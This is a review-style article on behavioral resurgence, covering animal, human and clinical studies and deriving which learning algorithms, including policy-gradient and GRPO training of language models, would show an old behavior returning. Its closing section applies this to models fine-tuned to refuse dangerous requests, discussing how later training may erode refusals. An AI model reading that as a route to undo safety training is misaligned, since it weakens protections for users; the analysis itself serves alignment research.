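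The best-performing model was a version of RaC2 that borrows from Davison and colleagues' contingency discriminability model, in which animals partly confuse which response produced which reward. Its extra complexity was therefore justified, at least for these data. But Klapes and colleagues compared only models from the RaC family, so the result is not evidence that RaC2 is better than momentum theory or context theory. The data also came from organisms simulated by an algorithm. If these organisms confuse their sources of reward more or less than rats and people do, a different version of the model could fit real behavior best.

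## Studies with people in the laboratory and the clinic

People also go back to old behaviors when a replacement is no longer reinforced, but the cause is harder to establish than in rats. An experimenter can't control what a student did before coming to the laboratory, and a therapist can't control what happens to a child at home. Laboratory studies avoid part of this problem by using responses that mean nothing outside the experiment, such as pressing a button on a screen.

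### Buttons, points and course credit

Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues summarize a typical experiment by Ritchey and colleagues (2021), who recruited adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In Phase 1, participants pressed an on-screen button more than 100 times a minute for points they could exchange for money. In Phase 2, only a second button earned points. Participants stopped pressing the first button and pressed the second more than 100 times a minute. When the second button also stopped earning points, they resumed pressing the first, about 40 times a minute.

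A person who finds that a button no longer works has an obvious reason to try whatever else is on the screen, which could explain what looks like strong resurgence. Sweeney and Shahan noted that some earlier studies with adults had offered only two options, so a participant who gave up on the second button could only go back to the first. In their own experiment, presses on the target increased no more than presses on an option that had never earned anything. Other computer experiments that gave adults an inactive option have usually had the same result.

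Sweeney and Shahan's result is more informative than a single failure to find resurgence, because their design gave the effect several chances to appear. Podlesnik, Ritchey and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Systematic Review of Procedures and Analyses*, classify Sweeney and Shahan's study as one of only two with an "inductive" design. Experimenters using this design count how many people in one group show resurgence, change the conditions for the next group accordingly, and continue until enough people show it or the experimenters give up.

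There is some better evidence that resurgence occurs in people. In Okouchi's study, students touched squares on a screen, and those who had once earned points for the target sequence returned to it at a higher rate than those who had not. Random exploration could not produce that difference, because it would affect both groups equally.

Many experiments lack the controls needed to tell resurgence from trying responses at random. Podlesnik and colleagues examined 200 laboratory experiments published from 1970 to 2020, 51 of them with human participants, but left out studies of clinical problem behavior.

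| Control condition | Experiments (of 200) |
|---|---|
| An inactive response that never earned a reward | 73 |
| Phase 2 without a rewarded alternative | 27 |
| No Phase 1, so the target never earned a reward | 6 |
| Alternative still rewarded in Phase 3 | 1 |

In 67 of the experiments, the researchers reported that target responding had increased but did not say what they compared it with. These counts include both human and animal experiments. The lack of an inactive response matters more in the human studies, because animals rarely make that response when it is available.

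The rewards in human studies are also often weak. In 21 of the 38 experiments with university students, the students received only course credit, which depended on how long they took part rather than how well they did. A student rewarded this way loses little when the points stop, and may click the old button out of curiosity.

### Loss of reward combined with other changes

Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues used the rarest of these controls by continuing to reward half of their 80 students for the alternative in Phase 3. The loss of reward and a 48-hour delay each brought back the old response. Students who experienced both changes clicked on the old key an average of 19.7 times a minute during the test. The rates of the two groups that experienced only one change add up to 21.6, which was not significantly different, so the researchers describe the effects as additive.

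The evidence for exact additivity is weak. Each of the four test trials lasted four seconds, so 19.7 clicks a minute is only about 1.3 clicks per trial. Adding the two rates also double-counts any clicking that would have happened without either change. A fairer comparison would subtract the rate of the students who experienced neither change. The game had no inactive key, so some of the clicking after the loss of reward could have been restlessness.

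Losing the reward and changing context together may have a larger effect than either change alone. Ritchey and colleagues trained people to press a button in one context and gave them the alternative in another. When the alternative stopped earning points, they returned some participants to the first context. These participants pressed the old button at a higher rate than the combined rates of the groups that experienced only one of the changes. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues caution that their own result probably depends on the particular rewards and delay they used.

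### Children with better and worse rewards

Patrick Romani used a similar button task with three patients, all children with developmental disabilities, in *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding*. The children pressed colored buttons on a tablet to earn 20 seconds with an activity. The better reward was the child's favorite activity, such as watching YouTube videos, and the worse one was the activity the child chose least often, such as doing puzzles. Romani confirmed the difference by gradually raising the number of presses required. All three children kept pressing at requirements at least five times as high for the favorite activity as for the other one.

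Each child then went through all three phases with each reward, using buttons of different colors. The table gives the average number of target presses per minute.

| Child | Reward | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diego, 14 | Better | 0.2 | 42.2 |
| Diego, 14 | Worse | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Daniel, 8 | Better | 2.0 | 9.9 |
| Daniel, 8 | Worse | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Tilly, 9 | Better | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Tilly, 9 | Worse | 3.8 | 4.5 |

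Romani concludes that all three children showed more resurgence with the better reward. The averages for Diego and Daniel support this, but Tilly, on average, pressed the target slightly less in Phase 3 than in Phase 2 with the better reward. Romani defined resurgence as a rise from the last session of Phase 2 to the first session of Phase 3, which may not show in the average for a whole phase.

Even Diego's large increase may reflect a general rise in button pressing. He also pressed the alternative button almost three times as fast after it stopped working, and there was no inactive button to show whether he was pressing everything more. Because each child earned the same activity in Phase 1 and Phase 2, the experiment also can't show whether the quality of the original reward or of the alternative's reward made the difference.

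*The Impact of Teaching Multiple Responses on Resurgence of Target Behavior* (2025) tested whether people return to an old behavior less if they have learned several other responses. It compared four pairs of participants, with one person in each pair assigned to a test condition and the other to a control condition. The old response came back in three of the four people in the test condition and two of the four controls. The test participant had the larger increase in one pair and the control participant did in another, so teaching several responses had no clear benefit.

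### Why therapists have to thin the reward

Functional communication training (FCT) starts with an assessment of what a child gets from destructive behavior, such as attention, a favorite toy or a break from schoolwork. The therapist then teaches the child to ask for the same thing, for instance by handing over a card. The child gets it after every request but no longer gets it for hitting or self-injury.

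Functional communication training (FCT) is very effective at first. Greer and colleagues (2016) followed 25 courses of FCT and found that destructive behavior fell by 92% on average. But children who have learned that asking works may ask constantly, including when their parents are busy, so therapists gradually reward requests less often before they hand the treatment over to the family.

One method of thinning is to alternate periods when asking works with periods when it doesn't, and to signal to the child which is which. Both might last a minute at first, and the therapist then lengthens the periods when asking doesn't work to four minutes. Another method is to take the card away during those periods. A child who wants a break from schoolwork may have to follow more and more instructions before asking works.

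Each step makes conditions worse for the alternative behavior, so each could cause resurgence. In *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* (2018), Briggs, Fisher and colleagues reviewed the records of Greer's 25 courses to see how often this happened. The 20 patients were 2 to 19 years old, and most had an intellectual disability. Destructive behavior resurged at least once in 19 of the 25 courses (76%) and at 47 of the 111 individual steps (42%).

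| What the destructive behavior had earned | Courses with resurgence | Steps with resurgence |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from demands | 8 of 8 | 21 of 42 |
| Toys or other items | 6 of 9 | 11 of 25 |
| Attention | 3 of 4 | 10 of 27 |
| Control over what others do | 1 of 3 | 3 of 14 |
| Attention and items | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |

Resurgence was most consistent in children who had used the behavior to escape demands. Briggs and colleagues suggest this may be because thinning exposes these children to more of the instructions they want to avoid, whereas a child who wants a toy only has to wait longer. The groups are too small to establish that resurgence differs between them.

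### How much of the increase is due to thinning

The 42% figure depends heavily on how Briggs and colleagues defined resurgence. They counted it whenever the highest rate of the old behavior in the first three sessions of a new step exceeded the highest rate in the last five sessions of the previous step.

Ordinary fluctuation would often meet this criterion. If thinning had no effect and the rates in the eight sessions varied at random, the highest rate would fall in one of the three new sessions three times out of eight, or 37.5% of the time, which is close to the observed 42%. The true chance rate is probably lower, because sessions without destructive behavior produce ties, which did not count as resurgence. Still, the percentage alone is not enough to determine how many of the 47 increases were due to thinning.

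The size of the increases is better evidence. At the steps with resurgence, the highest rate of destructive behavior rose from an average of 13% of the pretreatment rate to 66%, about a fivefold increase. These averages exaggerate the typical effect of thinning because they cover only the steps at which the rate went up. Still, the rate reached or exceeded its pretreatment average at eight steps, in 6 of the 25 courses, and a return to that level is serious for a family whatever its cause.

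In every case, the behavior declined again, and the therapists reached their planned schedule in 88% of the courses. These therapists were highly trained and worked in a setting designed for the purpose. Briggs and colleagues warn that parents may be more likely than therapists to reinforce the behavior when it returns, which would make it persist.

### Four strategies based on momentum theory

Behavioral momentum theory implies that therapists could reduce resurgence by changing the reward schedules or the length of treatment. A group of clinical researchers tested these strategies in four studies over several years. In August 2026, Mitteer and colleagues combined the results and added three new cases. The combined data cover 24 children aged 3 to 16 whom doctors or families had referred for severe destructive behavior. Twenty of the children had autism.

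Each child went through the three phases under two conditions, a test condition that included one of the strategies and a control condition that did not. In Phase 1, destructive behavior earned the reward that had maintained it. In Phase 2, only requests earned it, and in Phase 3, neither did. Mitteer and colleagues compare Phase 3 to a day when a child asks for a tablet whose battery is dead. To help the child tell the conditions apart, the therapists used rooms with different colors, for example yellow lights and posters for one condition and blue for the other.

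The four strategies were:

- **Lean reward for the target.** Destructive behavior earned its reward less often in Phase 1, for example on a VI 90-second schedule instead of VI 20 seconds.
- **Lean reward for the alternative.** Requests earned the reward less often in Phase 2, for example on a VI 72-second schedule instead of VI 4 seconds.
- **Longer treatment.** Phase 2 had three times as many sessions.
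- **All three combined.**

Mitteer and colleagues left out three children whose destructive behavior stayed low in Phase 3 under both conditions, since there was no resurgence to reduce. For the other 21, they averaged the first three sessions of Phase 3 in each condition and calculated how much lower the average was with the strategy than without it. They did this first with rates as a proportion of the child's Phase 1 rate, and then with responses per minute.

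| Strategy | Children who improved, as a proportion of Phase 1 | Median reduction | Children who improved, by raw rate | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean reward for the target | 6 of 6 | 67% | 3 of 6 | 10% |
| Lean reward for the alternative | 1 of 3 | −97% | 1 of 3 | −48% |
| Longer treatment | 4 of 6 | 47% | 4 of 6 | 37% |
| All three combined | 6 of 6 | 64% | 4 of 6 | 32% |

A negative reduction is an increase. The scale is lopsided because a strategy can reduce a behavior by at most 100% but can increase it by any amount.

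The combined strategy and lean reward for the target look very successful on the first measure. But on the second measure neither does clearly better than longer treatment, and half of the children given lean reward for the target were more destructive in Phase 3 than they were without it.

### Why the two measures disagree

The measures give different results because the first is a proportion of the Phase 1 rate, which lean reward can raise. A child who is rewarded less often for hitting may hit more to get the reward, and the same amount of hitting in Phase 3 is then a smaller proportion of the Phase 1 rate.

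The effect is easy to calculate. Let T₁ and T₃ be a child's rates in Phases 1 and 3 with the strategy, and C₁ and C₃ the rates without it. The two measures are then:

Reduction in raw rate = 1 − T₃/C₃

Reduction as a proportion of Phase 1 = 1 − (T₃/C₃) × (C₁/T₁)

Suppose lean reward doubles the rate of hitting in Phase 1, from 4 to 8 times a minute, and the child then hits 4 times a minute in Phase 3 under both conditions. Measured by the raw rate, lean reward does not reduce resurgence. Measured as a proportion of the Phase 1 rate, it reduces resurgence by half, because hitting returns to 50% of its Phase 1 rate with lean reward and 100% without it.

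For example, in Phase 3, Owen, a 15-year-old in the study, was destructive 11 times a minute in the condition with lean reward and 9.8 times a minute in the other, so the strategy appears to have made his behavior slightly worse. As a proportion of his Phase 1 rates, however, his results show a clear improvement. The two measures agree much better for longer treatment and for lean reward for the alternative, because those strategies did not change the Phase 1 schedules.

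For some children, the choice of measure makes little difference. Erica, for example, engaged in destructive behavior once a minute in Phase 3 with the combined strategy and 5.5 times a minute without it, and her proportional results showed a similar pattern.

The proportional measure is the right one for testing the theory, because the momentum equation gives the target's rate as a fraction of its Phase 1 rate. But parents and therapists have to deal with the number of blows, so the raw rate better shows whether a strategy protects anyone. By that measure, the best result in the table is improvement in four of six children. If a strategy had no effect and each child was equally likely to do better or worse, four or more of the six would still improve about a third of the time.

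Lean reward for the target is also hard to use in practice because it has to come before treatment. By then, most of the child's experience with the behavior has already taken place at home or at school. A therapist can change only the short Phase 1 in the clinic, and during that phase the children on lean schedules were destructive an average of 6.3 times a minute. For a child who bites or bangs their head, the risk of injury may outweigh an uncertain benefit later.

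### What the results mean for the theories

The results on lean reward for the target fit momentum theory, at least by the measure the theory uses. Results from the other two strategies give it little support. The theory predicts less resurgence after lean reward for requests, but two of the three children showed considerably more. A result from only three children is weak evidence by itself, but Craig and Shahan also failed to confirm the prediction in rats.

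Later studies have also found little evidence that longer treatment reduces resurgence. Mitteer and colleagues report that Greer and colleagues tested a much wider range of treatment lengths and still found no consistent effect. Laureano and colleagues, a different research group, analyzed 40 clinical cases and found only a weak, nonsignificant correlation between the time spent rewarding the alternative and the size of the later resurgence. Such a correlation could miss a real benefit if therapists keep the most difficult patients in treatment longest. The experiments don't have that weakness because the researchers set the treatment length.

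The success of the combined strategy doesn't resolve the theory's problems, because the strategy included lean reward for the target, which may account for the whole improvement on the proportional measure. In the first study of the combination, Fisher and colleagues also gave the children occasional free rewards in Phase 3 to make the change harder to notice. They later dropped these rewards because free rewards can bring back an old behavior by reinstatement.

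Mitteer and colleagues conclude that momentum theory is an imperfect guide for clinicians and recommend the choice model, Resurgence as Choice, instead. But both theories predict less resurgence after a longer Phase 2, so if treatment length makes no difference, that is a problem for both.

Therapists have no good reason to delay thinning in the hope that a long period of generous reward will protect the child from resurgence. Mitteer and colleagues also see no sign that starting with generous reward makes later resurgence worse, so the usual sequence of rewarding every request and then thinning seems reasonable.

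### Thinning and on/off training

Thinning with signaled periods closely resembles the on/off training that reduced resurgence in rats. The main differences are that the therapist signals each period and gradually lengthens the periods without reward.

Destructive behavior came back in 19 of Briggs's 25 courses during thinning, which corresponds to the off sessions in Phase 2 of the rat experiments. These returns don't rule out a later benefit, because the rats that Shahan and colleagues tested benefited from off sessions only in Phase 3. To find out whether thinning protects children in the same way, researchers would have to compare children with and without it in a later test in which all requests go unanswered.

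Such a comparison could also test whether gradual thinning is safer than rapid thinning. Greer's therapists lengthened the periods without reward gradually in 10 courses and rapidly in 15, but Briggs and colleagues report how often resurgence occurred for each type of reward the behavior had earned, not for each speed of thinning. The laboratory evidence is also limited. Of the 200 experiments that Podlesnik and colleagues reviewed, 16 tested thinning or other gradual reductions in reward, and only five tested alternation between reward and extinction. Two of those five also tested the length of Phase 2.

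### From the clinic to the home

The clinical studies involved small numbers of children whose behavior was severe enough for specialized university clinics, where they worked with trained therapists in padded rooms. In Mitteer and colleagues' studies, the therapists also used variable-interval schedules, which make rewards easy to count but are not what they would usually use to treat a child. Each child experienced both conditions, so learning in one colored room may have carried over to the other and made the strategies look weaker than they are.

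The therapists controlled rewards only during sessions. If a parent gives in to a tantrum the evening before a Phase 3 session, the child may try the behavior again the next day, and the therapist will record an increase that looks like resurgence. If parents ignore tantrums at home, the child gets extra extinction that isn't in the data. A clinical study can therefore show that destructive behavior came back when requests stopped working, but it can't rule out that the behavior was still being rewarded somewhere else.

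## Which learning algorithms would show resurgence

Researchers have to infer how a rat or a child learns by observing its behavior, but programmers write an artificial system's learning rule, so anyone can calculate what the system will do when the reward for an alternative behavior stops. Whether the old behavior returns depends on the rule, and several commonly used rules would not produce resurgence.

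### Exponential averages

Many models in neuroscience and artificial intelligence estimate the value of an option with an exponentially weighted moving average. After each session, the estimate V moves a fixed fraction α of the way toward the latest reward rate R:

V_new = (1 − α)V_old + αR

Suppose again that a rat earns 120 rewards an hour from the target for five sessions and then 360 an hour from the alternative for five more. With α at 0.5, the target is worth 3.6 at the end of Phase 2 and the alternative 348.8, so the target has 1.0% of the total value. In Phase 3, R is zero for both levers and every session halves both values, so the target's share stays at 1.0%. A rat that followed the matching law might press less overall, but it would not go back to the target.

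This follows from the algebra alone, and two changes to the model would undo it. One is to combine a fast average with a slow one. If the rat gives equal weight to an average with α at 0.5 and another with α at 0.1, the target's share rises from 6% at the end of Phase 2 to 15% after five sessions without food. The share rises because the slow average still contains much of Phase 1 when the fast one has fallen almost to zero.

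The other change is to replace the matching law with the softmax rule, which makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^(V/τ), where V is the option's value and the temperature τ sets how random the choices are. Softmax depends on the difference between values instead of their ratio, so as both values approach zero, the choices become equally likely. The target then recovers, but any option that was never reinforced also becomes more likely.

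Exponential averaging also implies that preferences stay the same while an animal is away from the levers. The temporal weighting in Shahan and Craig's choice model implies that preferences drift back toward the option that used to be better. *How do animals weigh conflicting information about reward sources over time?* and the follow-up by Van Allsburg and Shahan tested these predictions in rats. In three of the experiments, lever A produced food nine times as often as lever B for 14 daily sessions. The experimenters then either ran two more sessions, with the rates swapped or made equal, or ran no more sessions. After 1 to 32 days in their home cages, the rats chose between the levers, neither of which now produced food. The table gives the percentage of presses on lever A.

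| Days before the test | Rates swapped at the end | Rates equal at the end | Rates never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 36% | 72% | 92% |
| 8 | 36% | 69% | 87% |
| 32 | 49% | 72% | 90% |

Neither exponential averaging nor temporal weighting explains all of these results. When the rates had swapped, preference for lever A rose significantly with the delay, which a single exponential average can't produce. But temporal weighting predicted a much earlier rise, to above 50%, and it fitted the whole experiment less well than exponential averaging. When the rates had become equal, preference hardly moved, and exponential averaging explained 85% of the variance, compared with about 55% for temporal weighting. Van Allsburg and Shahan point out that two opposite effects could have canceled out in this case, a recovery of the old preference and a drift toward indifference.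 The last column at least rules out the simplest form of that drift, in which rats choose at random once enough time has passed.

A combination of a fast and a slow average accounted for 98% of the variance in the results with swapped rates, but it had three adjustable parameters and only four test delays to fit. These experiments also tested how preference changes during a break, whereas a resurgence experiment removes the reward while the animal keeps responding.

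### Learning only from the option chosen

In the averages above, a session without food lowers the value of both levers. Many reinforcement learning algorithms instead change only the value of the option the learner has just chosen:

V_chosen ← V_chosen + α(r − V_chosen)

Here r is the reward from that single choice. Suppose that at the end of Phase 2 the alternative is worth 1 and the target is still worth 0.1, because the learner stopped trying it before its value reached zero. A third, inactive option has never been rewarded, so it is worth 0. If α is 0.1, each choice of the alternative after its reward stops removes a tenth of its remaining value, and after 22 choices it is worth slightly less than the target. A learner that always takes the most valuable option then switches to the target and never tries the inactive one. This is resurgence, and it includes the initial delay that Epstein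 saw in his pigeon.

A learner that chooses by softmax gives a less clear result. The next table shows its choices with the temperature at 0.2.

| Value of the alternative | Alternative chosen | Target chosen | Inactive option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (end of Phase 2) | 98.2% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 (during Phase 3) | 38.4% | 38.4% | 23.3% |

The target and the inactive option both become about 35 times as likely. The target rises from 1% to 38%, but only the difference between its 38% and the inactive option's 23% comes from the target's history. An experimenter who recorded only the target could easily attribute the whole rise to that history. If the target's value had fallen to zero in Phase 2, the two options would rise by the same amount.

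Leitenberg and colleagues proposed that resurgence occurs because the alternative prevents learning about the target. This explanation fits this algorithm better than it fits rats. The derivation yields the testable prediction that the more often an artificial learner tries the target without reward in Phase 2, the less the target should return.

Animals, too, can turn to responses that have never worked in a situation. In *Emergence of complex dynamics of choice due to repeated exposures to extinction learning*, Donoso, Packheiser and colleagues (2021) trained eight pigeons to peck left or right depending on the picture they had just seen. When pecks after one picture stopped earning food, the birds often switched to the other side, which had never been correct for that picture. They significantly preferred that side in nearly a third of the sessions, usually in runs of 5 to 25 choices.

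Donoso and colleagues considered whether the birds' switch to the other side was resurgence, since the birds had earned food on both sides in earlier sessions. But switching was most common in the first session, before the experiment had extinguished any response. Choosing the other side also still earned food after other pictures, so it was not an inactive option. In their model of the results, the colored light present during extinction becomes linked to the side that still earns food, which makes the birds more likely to choose that side when the usual response fails.

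A learner that learns only from the options it chooses can't discover that a penalty has ended if it stays away from the penalized option. Simulations in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) fit this reasoning. When Prasad removed an artificial bonus for visiting a "drug" location, the agents' excessive visits faded. When he removed a penalty that had made them avoid a threat, they kept avoiding it until he exposed them to it in gradual steps. This is only modest support, because the agents moved around small simulated worlds and the preprint has a single author. But it suggests that ending a penalty need not bring back a suppressed behavior by itself, as Nall and Shahan found in rats that had no alternative to lose.

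### Policy gradients

Developers often train language models with policy gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of different outputs directly. Each option i has a score called a logit, z_i, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities, π_i. When the learner chooses an option and receives reward r, the simplest version of the algorithm makes these changes:

Chosen option: Δz = η(r − b)(1 − π)

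Every other option: Δz_i = −η(r − b)π_i

In the first line, π is the probability of the chosen option. The learning rate is η, and b is the baseline, a running estimate of the expected reward. The difference r − b is the advantage, which is positive when a choice turns out better than expected and negative when it turns out worse.

By the end of Phase 2, the learner's reward estimate is about 1. When the reward stops, choosing the alternative has an advantage of −1. This lowers the alternative's logit and raises every other logit by ηπ_i, where π_i is that option's current probability. If η is 0.5 and the probabilities are 95% for the alternative, 4% for the target and 1% for an inactive option, one unrewarded choice of the alternative raises the target's logit by 0.02 and the inactive option's by 0.005. The logit of an old behavior that has kept some of its probability therefore rises more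 than that of a behavior that was always rare.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derived a nearly identical formula for language models, where the options are tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. They also trained models on mathematics problems using only penalties for wrong answers. One model's rate of correct first answers on a standard test rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, almost as high as the 76.3% it reached when training also rewarded correct answers. Penalizing wrong answers moved probability to better answers that the model could already produce. This is evidence that the redistribution matters in practice, but it is not resurgence, because nobody had first rewarded and then suppressed the correct answers.

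The formula for a single choice is misleading about resurgence, because in Phase 3 the target doesn't earn anything either. Choosing it also has an advantage of −1 and lowers its logit by 0.48. At the probabilities above, 100 choices would include about 95 of the alternative, which together raise the target's logit by 1.90. The one choice of the inactive option adds 0.02 and the four choices of the target subtract 1.92, so the expected change is exactly zero.

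The target can still become more likely for a while in a particular run, since the learner chooses it only about once in 25 tries. But when every option earns the same, this algorithm does not systematically restore the target's logit. The baseline also falls as the learner continues to earn nothing, which makes each later change smaller.

The expected changes no longer cancel if the alternative becomes worse than the target. Suppose the learner now loses a point each time it chooses the alternative, and neither gains nor loses any when it chooses the target. The target's logit then rises by an average of 0.019 per choice, four times as much as the inactive option's. Fontes, Todorov and Shahan likewise found that punishing an alternative can bring an old behavior back. For this kind of learner, penalizing the alternative triggers resurgence much more reliably than just ending its reward.

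Without a baseline, even the temporary movement disappears. If r and b are both zero, every change is zero, and the learner goes on choosing the alternative for nothing. The same happens in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, when it compares outputs that all earn the same reward. It has no learned baseline and calculates each output's advantage by comparing it with a group of the model's other outputs for the same prompt:

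A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

When every output in the group earns zero, each reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards no longer change the model.

### A pull toward an earlier model

GRPO can include another term that keeps working when all the advantages are zero. This is a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the version that existed before this stage of training. It discourages the model from changing more than the reward justifies. With such a penalty, training aims to maximize

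Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

where π(y) is the probability of output y, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total, so r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] must be the same for every output. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose the reference model shows an old behavior 80% of the time and its replacement 20% of the time, and that β is 0.1. A reward of 1 for the replacement multiplies its weight by e^10, or about 22,000, which reduces the old behavior to about 0.02% at the optimum. If developers then remove the reward but continue training with the penalty, the factor becomes 1 and the optimal rate of the old behavior returns to 80%. The table shows the effect of smaller cuts to the reward.

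| Reward for the replacement | Old behavior at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0 | 80% |

The odds of the old behavior against the replacement are 4·exp(−r/β), so each equal cut in r multiplies them by the same factor. Shahan, Browning and colleagues found a similar exponential relation in rats, but that doesn't mean rats have anything like a reference model.

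Of the rules considered so far, this one gives the largest and most predictable return. But the derivation only covers where training would end up, not how long it would take. The first steps could be slow, because a model that shows the old behavior once in 5,000 outputs has few occasions to learn from it. Zhu and colleagues also note that developers often make the penalty very small, or leave it out, when they train models to reason. Leaving it out removes the pull back toward the reference model. If developers had adopted the trained model as the new reference at the end of Phase 2, removing the reward would leave the old behavior at 0.02%.

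The return also doesn't depend on which behaviors were once rewarded. An output that the reference model produced 5% of the time would go back to 5% even if it had never been rewarded. If the reference model learned the old behavior by imitating human text instead of by being rewarded for it, the behavior's return would look like resurgence but wouldn't meet the definition.

All of these routes to resurgence require the model to keep learning. Once developers freeze its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), withholding reward can't change them, so it can't cause resurgence in any of these ways. A frozen model can still respond differently to different text, but that is more like the effect of a change in context.

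### Simulated organisms

Some researchers have simulated the three phases instead of deriving the result. They used J. J. McDowell's 2004 evolutionary theory of behavior, which treats an organism's possible behaviors as a population. The program performs one behavior at a time. When that behavior earns a reward, similar ones have more offspring in the next generation, and random mutations add variety. *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior* notes that McDowell's digital organism responded to changes in reward much as rats do.

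*Modeling resurgence with an evolutionary theory of behavior dynamics* (2022) reports that such organisms switched from a target behavior to an alternative when the rewards switched, and returned to the target when the alternative's rewards became less frequent or smaller. Larger cuts in reward produced more resurgence, as in live animals. *Examining resurgence and repetition with the evolutionary theory of behavior dynamics* (Falligant, Hagopian and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the whole procedure is repeated, and compares the results with those from four pigeons, which had generally shown more resurgence with each repetition. Klapes and colleagues describe the organisms' behavior over repeated tests as comparable to that of animals.

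These simulations show that an evolutionary algorithm can produce resurgence, but the reason is less clear. When no behavior earns a reward, nothing favors one over another, and mutation should gradually spread the population across all the behaviors available to the organism. The target would become more common, but so would behaviors that had never been rewarded. As with softmax, researchers would need an inactive control to measure how much the target's history of reward contributes.

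### Learners that infer hidden situations

Redish and colleagues (2007) and Gershman, Blei and Niv (2010) developed models in which a learner also works out which of several hidden situations it is in. During extinction, the learner can conclude that the situation has changed and store what it learns next separately, so extinction doesn't have to erase what it learned before.

*Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives a detailed model of rats that learn to fear a tone followed by a shock. Before each trial, the model gives every known situation a weight, which is larger the more often and the more recently that situation has occurred, and is never below 0.1. A new situation gets a weight of 0.2. The model multiplies each weight by the probability of the rat's latest observation in that situation. It then adjusts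 the rat's expectations for the situation the rat believes it is in, using the same kind of rule as in value learning.

Their equations show how fear can survive extinction. With the parameter values they chose, three pairings of tone and shock lead the rat to expect the tone with a probability of 0.744 and the shock with a probability of 0.795. In a new situation, it would expect them with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05. Suppose that by the next day the old situation has dropped to its minimum weight, and the tone comes without a shock:

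Old situation: 0.1 × 0.744 × 0.205 = 0.015

New situation: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.095

The rat is now 86% sure that the situation is new. It learns that the tone is harmless there, while its fear in the old situation stays nearly intact. If the tone had come with a shock, the rat would have been 92% sure that nothing had changed. Gradually making shocks less frequent might therefore work better than stopping them at once, because the rat would revise its old expectation instead of forming a new one.

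Gershman and colleagues had already tested this idea. They gave rats 24 tones after the original training, with shocks on the 1st, 3rd, 6th, 10th and 15th. Less fear returned in these rats, both after 30 days and after reminder shocks, than in rats whose shocks had stopped abruptly or become more frequent before stopping. The original model could not explain why it mattered whether shocks became less or more frequent, so Song and colleagues had to add assumptions, including that rats settle on the most likely explanation between sessions and forget their uncertainty about it. They also searched a grid of parameter values for the best match to the results, but the revised model still reproduces only the differences between the groups, not the exact amounts of fear.

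The same reasoning can apply to resurgence. Suppose a rat knows two situations, one in which only the target lever produces food and one in which only the alternative lever does. The probability that a minute of pressing produces no food is 5% on a lever that produces food, 100% on a lever that doesn't, and 50% in a new situation. The table shows how the rat's beliefs would change from an assumed starting point.

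| What has just happened | Only the target pays | Only the alternative pays | New situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of Phase 2 | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| One minute on the alternative without food | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| A second minute on the alternative without food | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| One minute on the target without food | 15% | 12% | 73% |

The rat has good reason to try the target after two minutes and to give up on it a minute later. It has no such reason to try an inactive lever, which never produced food in any situation the rat knows. After on/off training, the rat would also know a situation in which neither lever produces food, and could recognize that situation as soon as the food stopped.

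This derivation gives context theory the equation it lacked, but its prediction depends on the rat's starting beliefs. If the rat had started 60% sure of a new situation and only 5% sure that the target response would be rewarded, its confidence in a reward for the target would reach just 25% after two minutes. Experimenters would have to estimate these starting beliefs from other behavior before they could predict how much resurgence would occur.

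Whether a learner shows resurgence also depends on how far it generalizes extinction. According to Donoso and colleagues, the model by Redish and colleagues predicts that extinguishing one response to a signal suppresses every other available response to it. A learner like that would stop responding in Phase 3 instead of returning to the target. The pigeons that switched to the other side did not behave this way.

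## Language models: what returns when training toward a replacement ends

The stages of training a language model can line up with the three phases of a resurgence experiment. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and picks up habits from it. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a much smaller set of examples or with rewards. If fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests that it used to answer, answering them is the target behavior and refusing is the alternative. Phase 3 begins when someone trains the model on something else, such as mathematics, and no longer rewards or demonstrates refusals.

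Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning teach by example instead of by reward, so the return of a habit learned this way does not strictly meet the definition of resurgence. For interpreting the existing studies, the content of the later training matters more than this difference. The return of an old behavior is comparable to resurgence only if the later training leaves that behavior out, because a return after training on examples that contain it is reacquisition.

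### The compression argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behavior, a tendency they call elasticity. Their argument starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. If a model gives a token probability p, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict better therefore also makes it a better compressor. Ji and colleagues treat the model as a compressor of limited size that has to handle several datasets at once.

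Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller fine-tuning data, and D₃ a still smaller set of new data. In the combined data, the probability of any piece of text is an average weighted by the size of each set:

p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

According to Ji and colleagues' main theorem, adding D₃ makes the model worse at compressing both D₁ and D₂, but compression of D₂ worsens faster, by a factor on the order of |D₁|/|D₂|. If the pretraining data are a million times larger than the fine-tuning data, a little new training should damage the results of fine-tuning about a million times as fast as those of pretraining. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

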